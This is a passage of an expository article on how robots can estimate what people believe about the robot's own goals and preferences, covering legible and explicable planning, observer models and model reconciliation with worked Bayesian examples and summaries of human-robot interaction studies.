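# Robots that model what people believe about them: second-order theory of mind in planning and communication

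## Why a robot needs to know what a person believes about it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and preferences to another agent and to predict its behaviour from them. The term comes from research on chimpanzees in the 1970s, and developmental psychologists soon took it up to study when children grasp that other people can be wrong. Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, traces the first systematic attempt to give a robot this ability to a 2002 paper by Brian Scassellati. By 2018 the journal *Science Robotics* had listed theory of mind among the field's grand challenges.

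Most of the work since then concerns how a robot models what a person can see, what they want and what they are about to do. But people who share a kitchen, a hospital ward or a road with a robot also form views of what it is doing and what it prioritizes, and they act on those views by helping it, waiting for it or keeping clear of it. These views may well be wrong, and the robot needs to estimate them in order to correct them or allow for them. Estimating what a person believes about the robot's own beliefs, goals or preferences requires second-order theory of mind.

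### Beliefs about beliefs

A mislaid cup can illustrate the difference between first-order and second-order theory of mind. Two people share a kitchen, and one of them might say any of three things about the cup. "The cup is on the shelf" describes the world. "She thinks it is in the sink" describes the other person's belief about the world, and thinking this requires first-order theory of mind. "She thinks I think it is in the sink" describes her belief about the speaker's belief, which requires second-order theory of mind.

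A person's belief about where a cup is and her belief about where the speaker thinks it is support different predictions. If she thinks the cup is in the sink, she will look for it there. If she thinks the speaker believes it is in the sink, she will interpret the speaker's walk to the sink as a search for the cup and may call out to save the speaker the trouble, even though the speaker only went to rinse a spoon. She may do this even if she saw the cup on the shelf a minute earlier, so knowing what she believes about the cup is not enough to know what she believes about the speaker.

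A robot's first-order model is its estimate of what a person believes or wants about the world. Its second-order model is its estimate of what the person believes about the robot's own beliefs, goals or preferences. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, write the second kind as a nested sentence, "R thinks that [O thinks that R's goal is G]", where R is the robot and O is the observer. They point out that the inner belief belongs to the observer, so the robot has no access to it and can only estimate it. The nesting could continue indefinitely, but the second order is the lowest at which the model includes the person's view of the robot as something with aims of its own.

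Papers differ slightly on what counts as second-order. Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues (2024), in *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave*, include any estimate of what a person expects the robot to do next. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, are stricter. They class as first-order a system that estimated whether a child believed a storytelling robot was listening, because the child's belief concerned a plain fact.

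Either kind of model depends on perspective taking, which means working out how a situation looks to someone with different information or a different viewpoint, or what it implies for them. Lemaignan, Dillenbourg and Braboszcz, in *Mutual Modelling in Robotics*, borrow two levels of perspective taking from developmental psychology. Level 1 covers what another person perceives, such as whether an open cupboard door hides a shelf from them. Level 2 covers what a thing means to that person. Their example is a baby crawling towards a power socket while its mother watches. A robot with Level 1 can compute that the baby is looking at the socket and the mother at the baby, but it needs Level 2 to represent that the socket is attractive to the baby and the scene is dangerous to the mother.

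The standard test in psychology is the false-belief task. Sally puts a ball in one box and leaves, Anne moves it to another, and the experimenter asks a watching child where Sally will look. Robots have passed versions of this test by tracking who could see what, which Lemaignan and colleagues observe requires only Level 1. In a second-order version, Mary hides John's chocolate without noticing that he is watching, and the child is asked where Mary thinks John will look. In one study, 82 per cent of 40 children, aged nine on average, answered correctly. Reading a robot's movements is closer to the example of the baby and the socket, because two people with the same view of a robot arm can interpret the same motion differently.

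### Preferences, evidence and hidden states

People can often tell what a robot's goal is, such as bringing the tea, but not how it makes trade-offs on the way. Those trade-offs are its preferences, and roboticists usually write them as a reward function, a score calculated by multiplying each measurable feature of the robot's behaviour by a weight and adding the results. The robot picks the behaviour with the highest score.

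Suppose a robot carrying a cup loses one point for every second it takes, plus a penalty if it spills. Carrying the cup fast takes 4 seconds with a 5 per cent chance of a spill, and carrying it slowly takes 10 seconds with a 1 per cent chance. If the penalty is 50 points, the robot loses an average of 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 points going fast and 10 + 0.5 = 10.5 going slowly, so it goes fast. If the penalty is 300 points, it loses an average of 19 points going fast and 13 going slowly, so it goes slowly. Only the penalty differs between the two cases, and a person watching the robot cannot see it.

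People around a robot need to understand how it weighs its goals, because those weights govern what it will do in situations they have not yet seen. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a self-driving car that has to change lanes before a turn and brakes suddenly to merge behind another vehicle. A passenger who knows that the car values safety far above efficiency expects the braking, while one who doesn't may be frightened by it. Passengers need only a rough sense of the trade-off, not the equation. They can't learn this from every drive, since on an empty highway an aggressive car and a defensive car both keep to their lane at the speed limit.

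An observer has to infer the weight from the movement, and Bayes' rule gives the consistent way to do it. The rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence came in (the prior) by the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true (the likelihood), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Huang and colleagues model a human observer this way, with a prior over the possible weights and an update after each piece of driving, though they expect real people to make the inference only approximately.

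The robot is uncertain too, and a common framework for planning under uncertainty is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP consists of a set of possible states, actions that change the state with certain probabilities, observations that give clues to the state, and rewards. Because the robot is never sure of the true state, it keeps a probability distribution over the possible states, called its belief, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. Solving a POMDP means finding a rule that assigns an action to every belief so as to collect the most reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Problems of realistic size are too hard to solve exactly, so planners approximate the solution.

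Because a robot's choice of action depends on what the person believes, it can be worth taking a less direct action to learn more about the person. The review *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) describes a humanoid robot carrying an object with a person. The robot turns the object slightly to find out which way the person wants to go, while still moving it along.

### What intention-aware planning leaves out

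The most common use of these methods around people is intention-aware planning, in which the robot treats a person's goal as a hidden variable, estimates it from the person's actions and acts on the estimate. *Intention-Aware Motion Planning*, by Bandyopadhyay, Won and colleagues, applies this to a robotic golf cart meeting pedestrians. Each pedestrian was walking towards one of a few possible destinations, some of them across the road, and the cart updated the probability of each destination with every step the pedestrian took. It was safer and more efficient than a cart that simply stopped whenever a pedestrian came within a set distance, and than one that inferred the destination but relied on ready-made plans, each of which took one destination as known.

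Researchers still use this approach. Bai, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd*, applied it to driving among many pedestrians, where the vehicle must allow for being wrong about where they are going. Gupta, Aladum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery*, use it for a robot that must catch up with a moving person in simulated crowds of up to 200. When the robot first observes a person, it gives every candidate destination the same probability, then raises the probability of the destinations that best explain that person's steps.

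In each of these systems, the hidden fact about a person is where they are going. The golf cart's model of a pedestrian takes as input the cart's state, the pedestrian's state and the pedestrian's goal, and assumes that the pedestrian has perfect information about both states. The modelled pedestrian therefore reacts to where the cart is, but the model does not represent what the pedestrian thinks the cart will do next. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues grant that their assumptions may not hold exactly, but defend them as a reasonable trade-off between realism and the amount of computation. That seems fair for keeping a golf cart from hitting pedestrians.

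Inferring people's goals from their actions works less well when people with the same goal act differently because they hold different beliefs about the robot. Brooks and Szafir imagine people walking past a robot arm that is putting objects into a box. Someone who is confident that the arm will stay within reach of the box passes close by to save steps, while someone who thinks it might swing round to a new task takes a wider path to the same door. A planner whose only hidden variable is the destination has to attribute the wider path to a different destination or to noise.

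In a driving example from Parekh and colleagues, an autonomous car intends to merge while the driver beside it believes that the car will stay in its lane. Even if the car has estimated the driver's intentions perfectly, it may cause a collision unless it also knows that the driver isn't expecting the merge. In such cases, the car doesn't know what the driver predicts it will do, and the driver doesn't know the car's policy. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, includes this mutual ignorance in the general formulation of the problem, in which the person and the robot each act on a reward function whose parameters the other does not necessarily know.

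Parekh and colleagues find that work on modelling people typically stops at the person's goal, objective or intent. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, relays an argument from human-computer interaction research that one-way, first-order models are not enough and that a machine needs at least second-order models.

### One slow cup, two observers

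This gap goes from an inconvenience to an obstacle when a robot needs to communicate. A robot communicates a preference only by changing what someone believes about it, however expressive its movement is. Persiani and Hellström make the same point about goals. When a robot plans its actions to be legible, so that an observer can quickly tell which goal it is pursuing, it has the goal of making the observer think its goal is G. What the person ends up believing depends on both the evidence and what they already believed about the robot, so a robot that chooses signals for their effect needs an estimate of that prior belief.

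Take the cup-carrying robot again, and suppose that it carries a cup slowly with probability 0.9 if it prefers caution and with probability 0.3 if it prefers speed. (Even a hasty robot slows down now and then, for a full cup or a crowded room.) Two people are watching. Ana has spent years dodging delivery carts in hospital corridors and gives caution a probability of only 0.2. Ben has no such history and gives it 0.6. The robot carries one cup slowly across the room. By Bayes' rule, Ana's new probability is

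(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

and Ben's is

(0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.54 / 0.66 ≈ 0.82.

Ben and Ana saw the same act and reasoned from it in the same way. Ben is now fairly sure that the robot is careful, but Ana still thinks the robot more likely than not prefers speed.

A first-order model cannot tell them apart. Both want tea, both know where the cup is and both can see that it is full, so everything the robot has on record about their beliefs and wants concerning the world is identical. Whatever it decides to do next, it must decide for both. That would be a mistake, as a few more cups make clear. If each slow carry counts as fresh evidence, the two beliefs develop like this:

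| Probability given to caution | Before | After one slow carry | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Ben | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

If people calmly take a hot cup from the robot once they are about 80 per cent sure it is cautious, Ben needs one demonstration and Ana needs three. Ana will still flinch if the robot stops after one, but always giving three wastes Ben's time.

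Ana's and Ben's beliefs moved by nearly the same amount, 23 and 22 percentage points, but ended up in different places. A slow cup would have moved someone who was already nearly certain much less. Someone who had given caution a probability of 0.95 would have gone to 0.98, and someone who had given it 0.02 would have reached only 0.06.

The example is invented, but people do interpret robots this way. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018) had a robot arm carry a cup from a table to a handover point, always along the same path but with 20 different timings. They asked 61 people online to describe the robot in their own words. "Careful", "cautious" and "deliberate" were all among the fifteen most common words for the slow carries, but none of them was among the fifteen most common for the fast ones. In a follow-up, 40 people rated the motions on scales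 and judged a slower robot to be less confident and its cup to be heavier.

Those other readings matter because they show that the 0.9 and the 0.3 are also beliefs the observer holds about the robot. If Ana thinks the cup is so heavy that any robot would carry it slowly, she expects a slow carry equally whether the robot prefers speed or caution, and her 0.2 stays at 0.2 however often the robot repeats it. Zhou and colleagues also treat timing as Bayesian evidence, and their models of what viewers infer correlated strongly with the ratings. Their experiments show what people in general tend to infer from a motion, but not how much two observers like Ana and Ben would differ.

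### Why the robot cannot simply announce everything

A serious objection to modelling people's beliefs is that the robot could just tell them that it puts caution before speed, and do the same for its goals, its plans and whatever else they might get wrong. A clear and credible statement can outweigh what people believed before. Suppose Ana and Ben both think a cautious robot is 99 times as likely as a hasty one to say that it is cautious. Hearing the robot say so raises Ana's probability that it is cautious from 0.2 to 0.96 and Ben's from 0.6 to 0.99, so the difference between them hardly matters any more.

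Messages take up a person's attention, though, and a robot could say a great deal. Its reward function alone may have a dozen weights. Lemaignan and colleagues draw on research into how people handle this in conversation. Speakers don't usually establish full common ground, the information they take themselves to share. Doing so all the time would take far too much effort, and people seem to save it for when something has gone wrong or a lot depends on it, as when two surgeons discuss which operation to perform on which patient. The psychologist Herbert Clark explains this with his principle of least collaborative effort: producing a perfect utterance can take more effort than repairing the misunderstanding it would have prevented. A robot that follows the same principle tells the person only what they don't already know, and to work out what that is, it needs the second-order model that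 the announcements were supposed to replace.

People also interpret words using the beliefs they already hold. The figure of 99 above was Ana's estimate. If she suspects that the manufacturer loads the same reassuring sentence into every unit, cautious or not, the sentence tells her nothing. Sincere and relevant statements can also be misunderstood. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2025), in *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners*, consider a robot that is learning to sort cards and says "Reds belong in Pile 1." A human teacher may think the robot is completely certain and move on, when it has not yet worked out whether redness or the diamond symbol matters.

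*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, tested whether it helps to fit the message to the teacher's beliefs. People taught a hidden sorting rule to an on-screen learner by placing cards in bins, and the learner commented after each card. One version of the learner kept an estimate of what the teacher thought it knew. When that estimate differed from what it actually knew, it said so, for example by saying that the teacher seemed to want it to know that the rule was about shape, but that the rule could still be about fill. Two comparison versions had no such estimate. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers let them make two statements at a time as well, either when the first version would have done so or at random.

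Callaghan and colleagues analysed data from 30 people and found that the second-order learner's two-part comments led teachers to give more informative cards than either comparison learner's feedback did. People also rated its feedback as more useful (3.62 on average, against 3.14 for both of the others). The difference remained even when a comparison learner was allowed to say as much. But the benefit was modest. Sessions were no shorter, teachers felt no more confident, and many of them could not tell the learners apart, which the researchers attributed partly to the simplicity of the task. The objection therefore still holds in some cases. An announcement is probably the best thing a robot can do when a fact is rare, important and easy to state, and the person is listening and trusts the machine.

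### Where the second-order model should come from

The robot cannot directly observe Ana's 0.2 or Ben's 0.6. It could ask, but Brooks and Szafir call direct questions intrusive and potentially inefficient, and few people would tolerate answering them every time they wanted tea. Researchers disagree about what to do instead.

The simplest approach is to fix one observer in advance and plan for that observer whoever is present. Persiani and Hellström note that a robot with such a model built in needs no further input to carry out a task legibly. In the cup example, though, a robot that assumes everyone starts at 0.4 will conclude that one slow carry brings everyone to 0.67, which is too high for Ana and too low for Ben.

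A robot can also keep a separate record for each person of what they have seen it do and heard it say. Brooks and Szafir call this open-loop modelling, and they object that it requires knowing what the person believed at the start, which for Ana means knowing about the hospital carts.

Brooks and Szafir propose looking at what the person does. If Ana steps back as the arm approaches and Ben holds out a hand, the robot has evidence about what each expects of it and can correct its estimate. The usual framework for this is the interactive POMDP, in which the hidden state includes a model of the other agent. Brooks and Szafir concede that inferences from such small choices may be noisy.

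Jung doubts that a robot should even try to estimate what Ana believes. On this view, carrying the tea slowly has no fixed meaning for an observer to decode. Ana and the robot establish its meaning through how she responds to the movement and how the robot responds to her. Jung credits theory of mind with major advances but expects robots founded on it to reach a plateau in the social situations they can handle. If Jung is right, the robot should be good at noticing that Ana has hesitated and adjusting until she takes the cup, which it can do without estimating what she believed when it set out.

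## Planning for an assumed observer

An observer model is a robot's rule for how a person forms beliefs about it from what they see it do. Roboticists who write one model in advance and use it for everyone accept that people know and want different things. But they expect people to interpret actions in much the same way, because people expect agents to act efficiently.

Psychologists call this expectation the principle of rational action. Someone who sees a hand move straight towards a cup assumes it is reaching for the cup, because that movement would be a poor way to get anything else. Someone who already knows the cup is the target expects the hand to go straight there. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, cite studies in which even infants showed surprise when an action did not fit its goal, and one in which six-and-a-half-month-olds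 attributed goals to a humanoid robot as well as to people.

This is convenient for a robot because it already plans its own movements, so it can also work out which goals a movement would serve efficiently and predict what an observer will infer. It needs no data about the person and can finish the calculation before they arrive. Persiani and Hellström see this as a particular advantage for a robot that searches a dangerous building while a commander supervises from outside, because the commander never has to annotate a map or otherwise tell the robot what they are thinking.

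### Legible and predictable motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, used the principle to separate two properties that people tend to confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Dragan and Srinivasa compare the difference to handwriting. People scribble in a diary, as anyone would expect, but write more carefully when someone else has to read the note.

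The two properties conflict when possible goals are close together. Suppose two cups stand 40 centimetres in front of a robot's hand, one 10 centimetres left of centre and the other 10 centimetres right, and the robot is reaching for the right-hand cup. The predictable movement is a straight line. But halfway along it, the hand is only 5 centimetres right of centre, and an onlooker could easily think it was heading for the other cup.

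The observer in Dragan and Srinivasa's model compares detours. For each goal, the observer takes the cost of the movement so far, adds the cost of the cheapest way to finish, and subtracts the cost of the cheapest complete movement from the start. The result is the effort the robot would have wasted if that were its goal, and the probability of the goal falls exponentially with the waste:

P(goal | movement so far) ∝ exp(−waste) × P(goal)

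P(goal) is the observer's prior for that goal.

In this example, each 10 centimetres of path counts as one unit, and both cups have the same prior. Halfway along the straight line to the right-hand cup, the waste is 0 for that cup and 0.44 for the left-hand one, so the observer gives the right-hand cup a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.44) ≈ 0.61. If the hand instead swings out first, so that it is 15 centimetres right of centre halfway to the cups, the waste is 0.44 for the right-hand cup and 1.58 for the left-hand one. The probability of the right-hand cup rises to 0.76, and the movement is about a tenth longer than the straight one.

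A legible planner looks for the movement that keeps the probability the observer assigns to the true goal as high as possible throughout, with extra weight on the early part. In Dragan and Srinivasa's work, this optimization produced exaggeration, an old animators' technique, without their programming it into the robot. When the goal is the middle one of three cups, the same calculation keeps the path straight, because a swing to either side would suggest another cup.

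They tested the model on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a dot, a two-armed robot named HERB and a human arm. One group stopped the video as soon as they knew which of two objects the arm or dot was going for. This group averaged 6.75 for speed and accuracy combined with the legible movement and 5.73 with the predictable one, though the effect was small. Another group said how well each movement matched what they had expected. The movement meant to be predictable matched expectations better for the dot and the human arm, but not for HERB.

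The HERB result complicates the assumption of a single observer. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object unless HERB reached from the right. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. All five may well have expected HERB to be efficient, but they disagreed about what efficiency meant for such a robot. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that a predictable robot would have to adapt to its particular observer.

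The model also fails if a movement is odd enough. With two goals, a wider swing always scores higher, so an unrestrained planner could send the hand ever further out. Real observers may think that the robot is malfunctioning or has some other goal. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore capped the movement's cost and compared seven caps, using responses from 297 people. Legibility rose up to a moderate cap and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. Those who saw the moderate version were more confident about the goal than those who saw the most extreme one, and less inclined to believe that the robot was heading for neither object.

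### Filling tea orders with a robot

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) moved from videos to a shared physical task in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*. Eighteen people filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups while the person gathered the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins, so people who could tell early which cup it was reaching for could start early. After a practice round, each person did three rounds of four orders, one each with legible, predictable and functional motion. Functional motion was planned only to reach the cup without hitting anything. The third order was the most important test, because the two remaining cups stood far from the robot and close together. All the movements took the same time.

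On that order, people identified the cup 33 per cent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. Twelve preferred legible motion overall. The two kinds of motion worked equally well on the first order, where the cups were far enough apart for a straight reach to make the target clear.

But people did not finish the order significantly sooner. Some worked out the right cup early and then hesitated, looking back at the robot to check. Functional motion did much worse than the other two, and one person said the robot had "tricked" them. The comparison is a little unfair to functional motion, since the researchers deliberately chose the least legible functional paths from a small set to study motion that misleads people.

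People also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, and some called the straight reach inefficient. To check this, Dragan and colleagues asked 16 people online to imagine the robot's movement first and then choose the video that matched it better. They chose the straight reach about 70 per cent of the time. People who need to work out a robot's intention seem to come to regard whichever motion helps them as the natural one. However, people rated the robot's ability to reason about how to make its target easier to predict only slightly higher with legible motion (5.27 on average) than with predictable motion (5.11).

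*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) uses the observer model from this work to plan motion in front of several observers whose view may be limited. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a way to generate reaching movements at any chosen level of legibility, but tests it only in simulation. Observers' beliefs are harder to measure in trials with physical robots. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the researchers asked questions halfway through each simulated movement, but dropped them when 15 people worked with a physical robot arm, because stopping the arm would have disrupted the interaction and increased the risk to participants.

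### Learning what people expect of a plan

Reaching suits an assumed observer because people share a common-sense model of it, which is to go straight if possible. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) argue in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* that many tasks made up of separate steps have no such shared model. They study explicability, which is how close a robot's plan is to the plan the observer expected, given a known goal. They treat predictable motion as the same idea applied to movement. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) use "predictability" more narrowly in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, to mean how easily an observer can anticipate the next few actions.

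A robot can make explicable plans only if it knows what people expect and how much each departure bothers them. To find out what people expect of a self-driving car, Kulkarni and colleagues gave 20 licensed drivers a questionnaire and built a model from the majority answers. All 20 said that the car should signal before changing lanes. They disagreed about whether it should signal when it starts to swerve from the centre of its lane (11 said no), so the researchers left that point out of the model.

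The drivers also watched simulated plans and marked each action as explicable or not. A plan's score was the share of its actions marked explicable. Kulkarni and colleagues then measured how far each plan was from the nearest expected plan in three ways, comparing the plans' actions, the links by which one action makes the next possible, and the sequence of situations each plan produces. They trained a statistical model to predict the drivers' scores from these distances.

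A lane change shows why comparing the actions is not enough. In one plan, the car moves across and then turns on its indicator. In the other, it turns on the indicator first. Both plans contain the same actions, so the distance between them is zero by that measure, but a driver expects only the second.

The learned model accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the driving scores and 75 per cent in the scores for a delivery robot. In a more demanding test, the researchers used the model to guide a planner through 13 new driving problems. People rated the resulting plans as more explicable than the most efficient plans on all 13, though in seven cases the explicable plan was less efficient. The delivery robot's explicable plan was also less efficient, because it made separate trips with a drink and an electronic device so that a spill could not damage the device. The most efficient plan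 was to carry both on one tray.

### Changing what people expect

A robot that finds a better plan than the one people expect can keep that plan and correct their expectations. Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish three models. The robot's model describes its actual goals and capabilities, the person's model describes the person's own, and the person's model of the robot describes what the person believes the robot's goals and capabilities are.

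The robot has to estimate both the person's own model and the person's model of the robot. It uses the first estimate to anticipate what the person will do and help them, and the second to work out what they expect from it. The robot may be unable to meet those expectations, because a plan that looks ideal to the person may depend on a route that is blocked or an ability the robot lacks.

Model reconciliation means explaining a plan by correcting the person's model of the robot until the plan makes sense in it. Usually, this means the plan must be optimal in the corrected model. The robot can leave the person's other mistakes uncorrected if they don't affect whether the plan is optimal.

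Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, show how a robot can decide between explaining its plan and conforming to expectations. They assume the robot knows the person's model of it, although Sreedharan and colleagues also consider robots that know only part of that model or have to assume a typical one. In the 2017 paper's example, a robot explores a collapsed building while a commander outside follows its progress on an old map. Rubble has blocked the passage the commander expects it to use, and fallen walls have opened a shortcut. The robot can take the shortcut and explain three changes to the map, or it can do more work by clearing rubble from another corridor and explain only that the expected passage is blocked.

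The planner chooses the plan and explanation with the lowest value of

number of facts explained + α × extra cost of the plan

The extra cost is the plan's cost minus that of the robot's lowest-cost plan, and α sets how much it matters. If α is 0, the robot will accept any extra cost to avoid explaining itself. If α is large enough, the robot follows its lowest-cost plan and gives the shortest explanation that justifies it.

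In a study based on this scenario, the cheapest plans cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 facts of explanation. The fully explicable plans cost 16 and needed none, while compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one. If these averages were three options on a single map, the formula would compare them as follows:

| Plan | Facts explained | Cost | Total at α = 0.1 | Total at α = 0.3 | Total at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
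| Cheapest | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Explicable | 0 | 16 | 1.05 | 3.15 | 10.5 |

The robot would choose the explicable plan at 0.1, the compromise at 0.3 and the cheapest plan at 1.

In the study, 27 people played the commander and judged, on each of 12 maps, whether the robot's plan was the best one available. They won 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and could buy an explanation for 5. As the researchers had hoped, people bought fewer explanations for explicable plans. But they still bought one about a third of the time, even though those plans were the best possible on the maps they were shown.

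The scoring encouraged caution, which probably explains some of this. Chakraborti and colleagues also point out that people are not perfect planners, so they may not recognize the best plan in their own model. When the plans were inexplicable, participants seemed to fall into two groups, one of which asked for explanations much more than the other. The researchers take this as a reason to learn α from each person.

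Finding the best combination can also take a long time, because the planner has to try many versions of the person's model and make a new plan in each. On one problem with a robot bartender, the search took 19 seconds when the robot's model and the person's model of it differed in two ways, and 93 minutes when they differed in ten.

### Persiani and Hellström's method

Persiani and Hellström extend legibility from continuous movements to plans made of separate actions. Their paper appeared online in 2026, but a planning and robotics workshop accepted it in 2021 and its references stop in 2020, so it does not cover later work.

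The robot's task is written in the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for the starting situation, the goal, the available actions, and what each action requires and changes. The method first uses ordinary planning software to generate up to 200 different plans that reach the true goal. It then uses a map called T to convert the robot's description into the observer's version of it. The map combines two first-order models into a second-order model. One goes from the robot's description to the robot's estimate of how the observer sees the task, and the other goes from there to how the observer pictures the robot's planning.

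In the building search, the robot's version of the task includes its real destination and the obstacles it has detected. The robot estimates that the commander's version has no obstacles and that any room could be the destination. It calculates a plan's cost in its own version and the plan's legibility in the commander's. In Persiani and Hellström's illustration, the robot deliberately crosses some obstacles because the easier route would have taken it towards other rooms.

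*Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* describes an earlier method that also infers an agent's goal with ordinary planning software, but it requires the agent and the observer to have complete information about the starting situation. Persiani and Hellström's map allows their information to differ.

The next step is to estimate which goal the observer will infer. For each possible goal, the method calculates a rationality ratio:

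R = cost of the best plan / cost of the best plan that contains the observed actions

Suppose the robot has made its first few moves through the building. The best route to the laboratory takes 10 moves and can begin with those moves, so the ratio for the laboratory is 10/10 = 1.0. The best route to the office takes 8 moves, but any route that includes the observed moves takes at least 10, so the ratio for the office is 8/10 = 0.8.

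A formula from physics, the Boltzmann distribution, turns these ratios into probabilities. Each goal gets a weight of exp(R/τ), where the temperature τ sets how strongly the observer favours goals that would make the robot's actions efficient. If τ is 0.1, the weights are e^10 for the laboratory and e^8 for the office. An observer who thought the two equally likely at the start now gives the laboratory a probability of

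e^10 / (e^10 + e^8) = 1 / (1 + e^−2) ≈ 0.88.

That figure depends heavily on the temperature. With the same moves, it would be 0.55 at a temperature of 1 and 0.98 at 0.05. It also depends on the prior. At the original temperature, an observer who had given the laboratory a probability of only 0.2 would reach 0.65. Someone has to choose these values before the robot meets its observer, and they determine how far out of its way the robot will go to be clear.

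Using a ratio is itself an assumption about people. Two wasted moves reduce the ratio to 0.8 on a job that should take 8 moves, but only to 0.95 on one that should take 38. Dragan and Srinivasa's observer uses the difference instead of the ratio, so it would treat the two cases alike.

The method chooses among its initial plans by scoring how close to certain the observer would be about that goal, averaged over all the steps, and subtracting a penalty for the plan's cost. The parameter γ sets the size of the penalty.

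Persiani and Hellström tested the method on nine standard sets of planning problems, with ten problems from each and four possible goals per problem. The table gives results for four of the sets in the condition where the simulated observer saw everything. Legibility and plan length are both relative to the lowest-cost plan, so a legibility of 1.32 means 1.32 times the legibility of that plan.

| Problem set | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Length, γ = 0.01 |
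|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks world | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |

In the campus problems, plans could be made more legible with little added length, but in the grid problems the gain hardly justified the longer plans. In logistics and blocks world, some loops of actions raise the legibility score each time the robot repeats them, so plans grew to three or six times the necessary length. A small penalty removed much of this extra length, but also much of the gain in legibility. When γ was 0.1, the plans were almost as short as possible but, averaged over all nine sets, only about 2 per cent more legible than the shortest ones.

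The researchers also simulated observers who missed up to 80 per cent of the robot's actions or their details. In logistics, the possible gain in legibility without a penalty fell from 3.08 to 1.15, but in intrusion-detection problems it rose from 1.00 to 1.16. Persiani and Hellström conclude that it is hard to predict how legibility will behave with real data.

These tests used a simulated observer instead of human participants. The observer judged plans by the same rule that the planner had used to choose them, so the results show what a robot can gain if the rule captures human judgement. Persiani and Hellström leave the question of whether it does to future work. Persiani (2022) later applied the idea to agents that follow a learned policy, steering them away from actions that would be just as likely under a different policy.

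### Goals, shared descriptions and attention

Each of these legibility calculations starts from a list of goals that the observer is assumed to have in mind. The people who decided that the robot was after neither object had thought of a goal that was not on the list. The list can also be too long. If the commander already knows that the robot is going to either the laboratory or the office, the robot gains nothing by avoiding the other rooms. Huang and colleagues list reward functions instead of goals, but a designer still has to decide which ones people will consider.

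The robot and the observer also need compatible descriptions of the task. Persiani and Hellström assume that every plan in the robot's description has exactly one valid counterpart in the observer's. Kulkarni and colleagues had to match some of the car's actions by hand to actions in the model of what drivers expected. Matching becomes harder when a robot has learned its own representation of the task, because there may be no existing words for what it needs to explain. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest learning to connect such representations to concepts that the person supplies.

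The observer also has to be watching. In the tea task, people had good reason to watch the arm, since they could not choose their ingredients until they knew which cup it was reaching for. Someone walking down a corridor may be looking at a phone. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares robots that make their destination clear with robots that make clear which side they will pass on. According to its title, the effects of legible motion depend on which of these the robot conveys and on whether the person is distracted.

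Even an attentive observer's expectations can change during a task. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) criticizes methods that treat expectations as known and static, and uses Bayesian inference to predict how expectations will change. A commander who has seen the robot take the new shortcut once will probably expect it to do so again, but one who missed this while on the phone will still expect it to use the old passage.

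## Tracking what the person has seen and been told

A robot that plans for an assumed observer has the same expectations of a commander who saw it take the shortcut as of one who was on the phone. It could distinguish between them with open-loop tracking, which relies on a record of what each person has seen and heard, without checking that record against their actions. The robot can use cameras and microphones to find out who was present, what was in view and what anyone said.

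The strongest case for this approach is that it fits the individual without requiring the robot to read hidden states. If Ben left the kitchen before the robot moved his cup, the robot has good reason to assume he thinks the cup is where he left it. The robot doesn't need a theory of Ben's character to assume this, and anyone who had watched the same events would agree. If the assumption is wrong, an engineer can find the faulty entry in the record.

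### How much shared knowledge a remark needs

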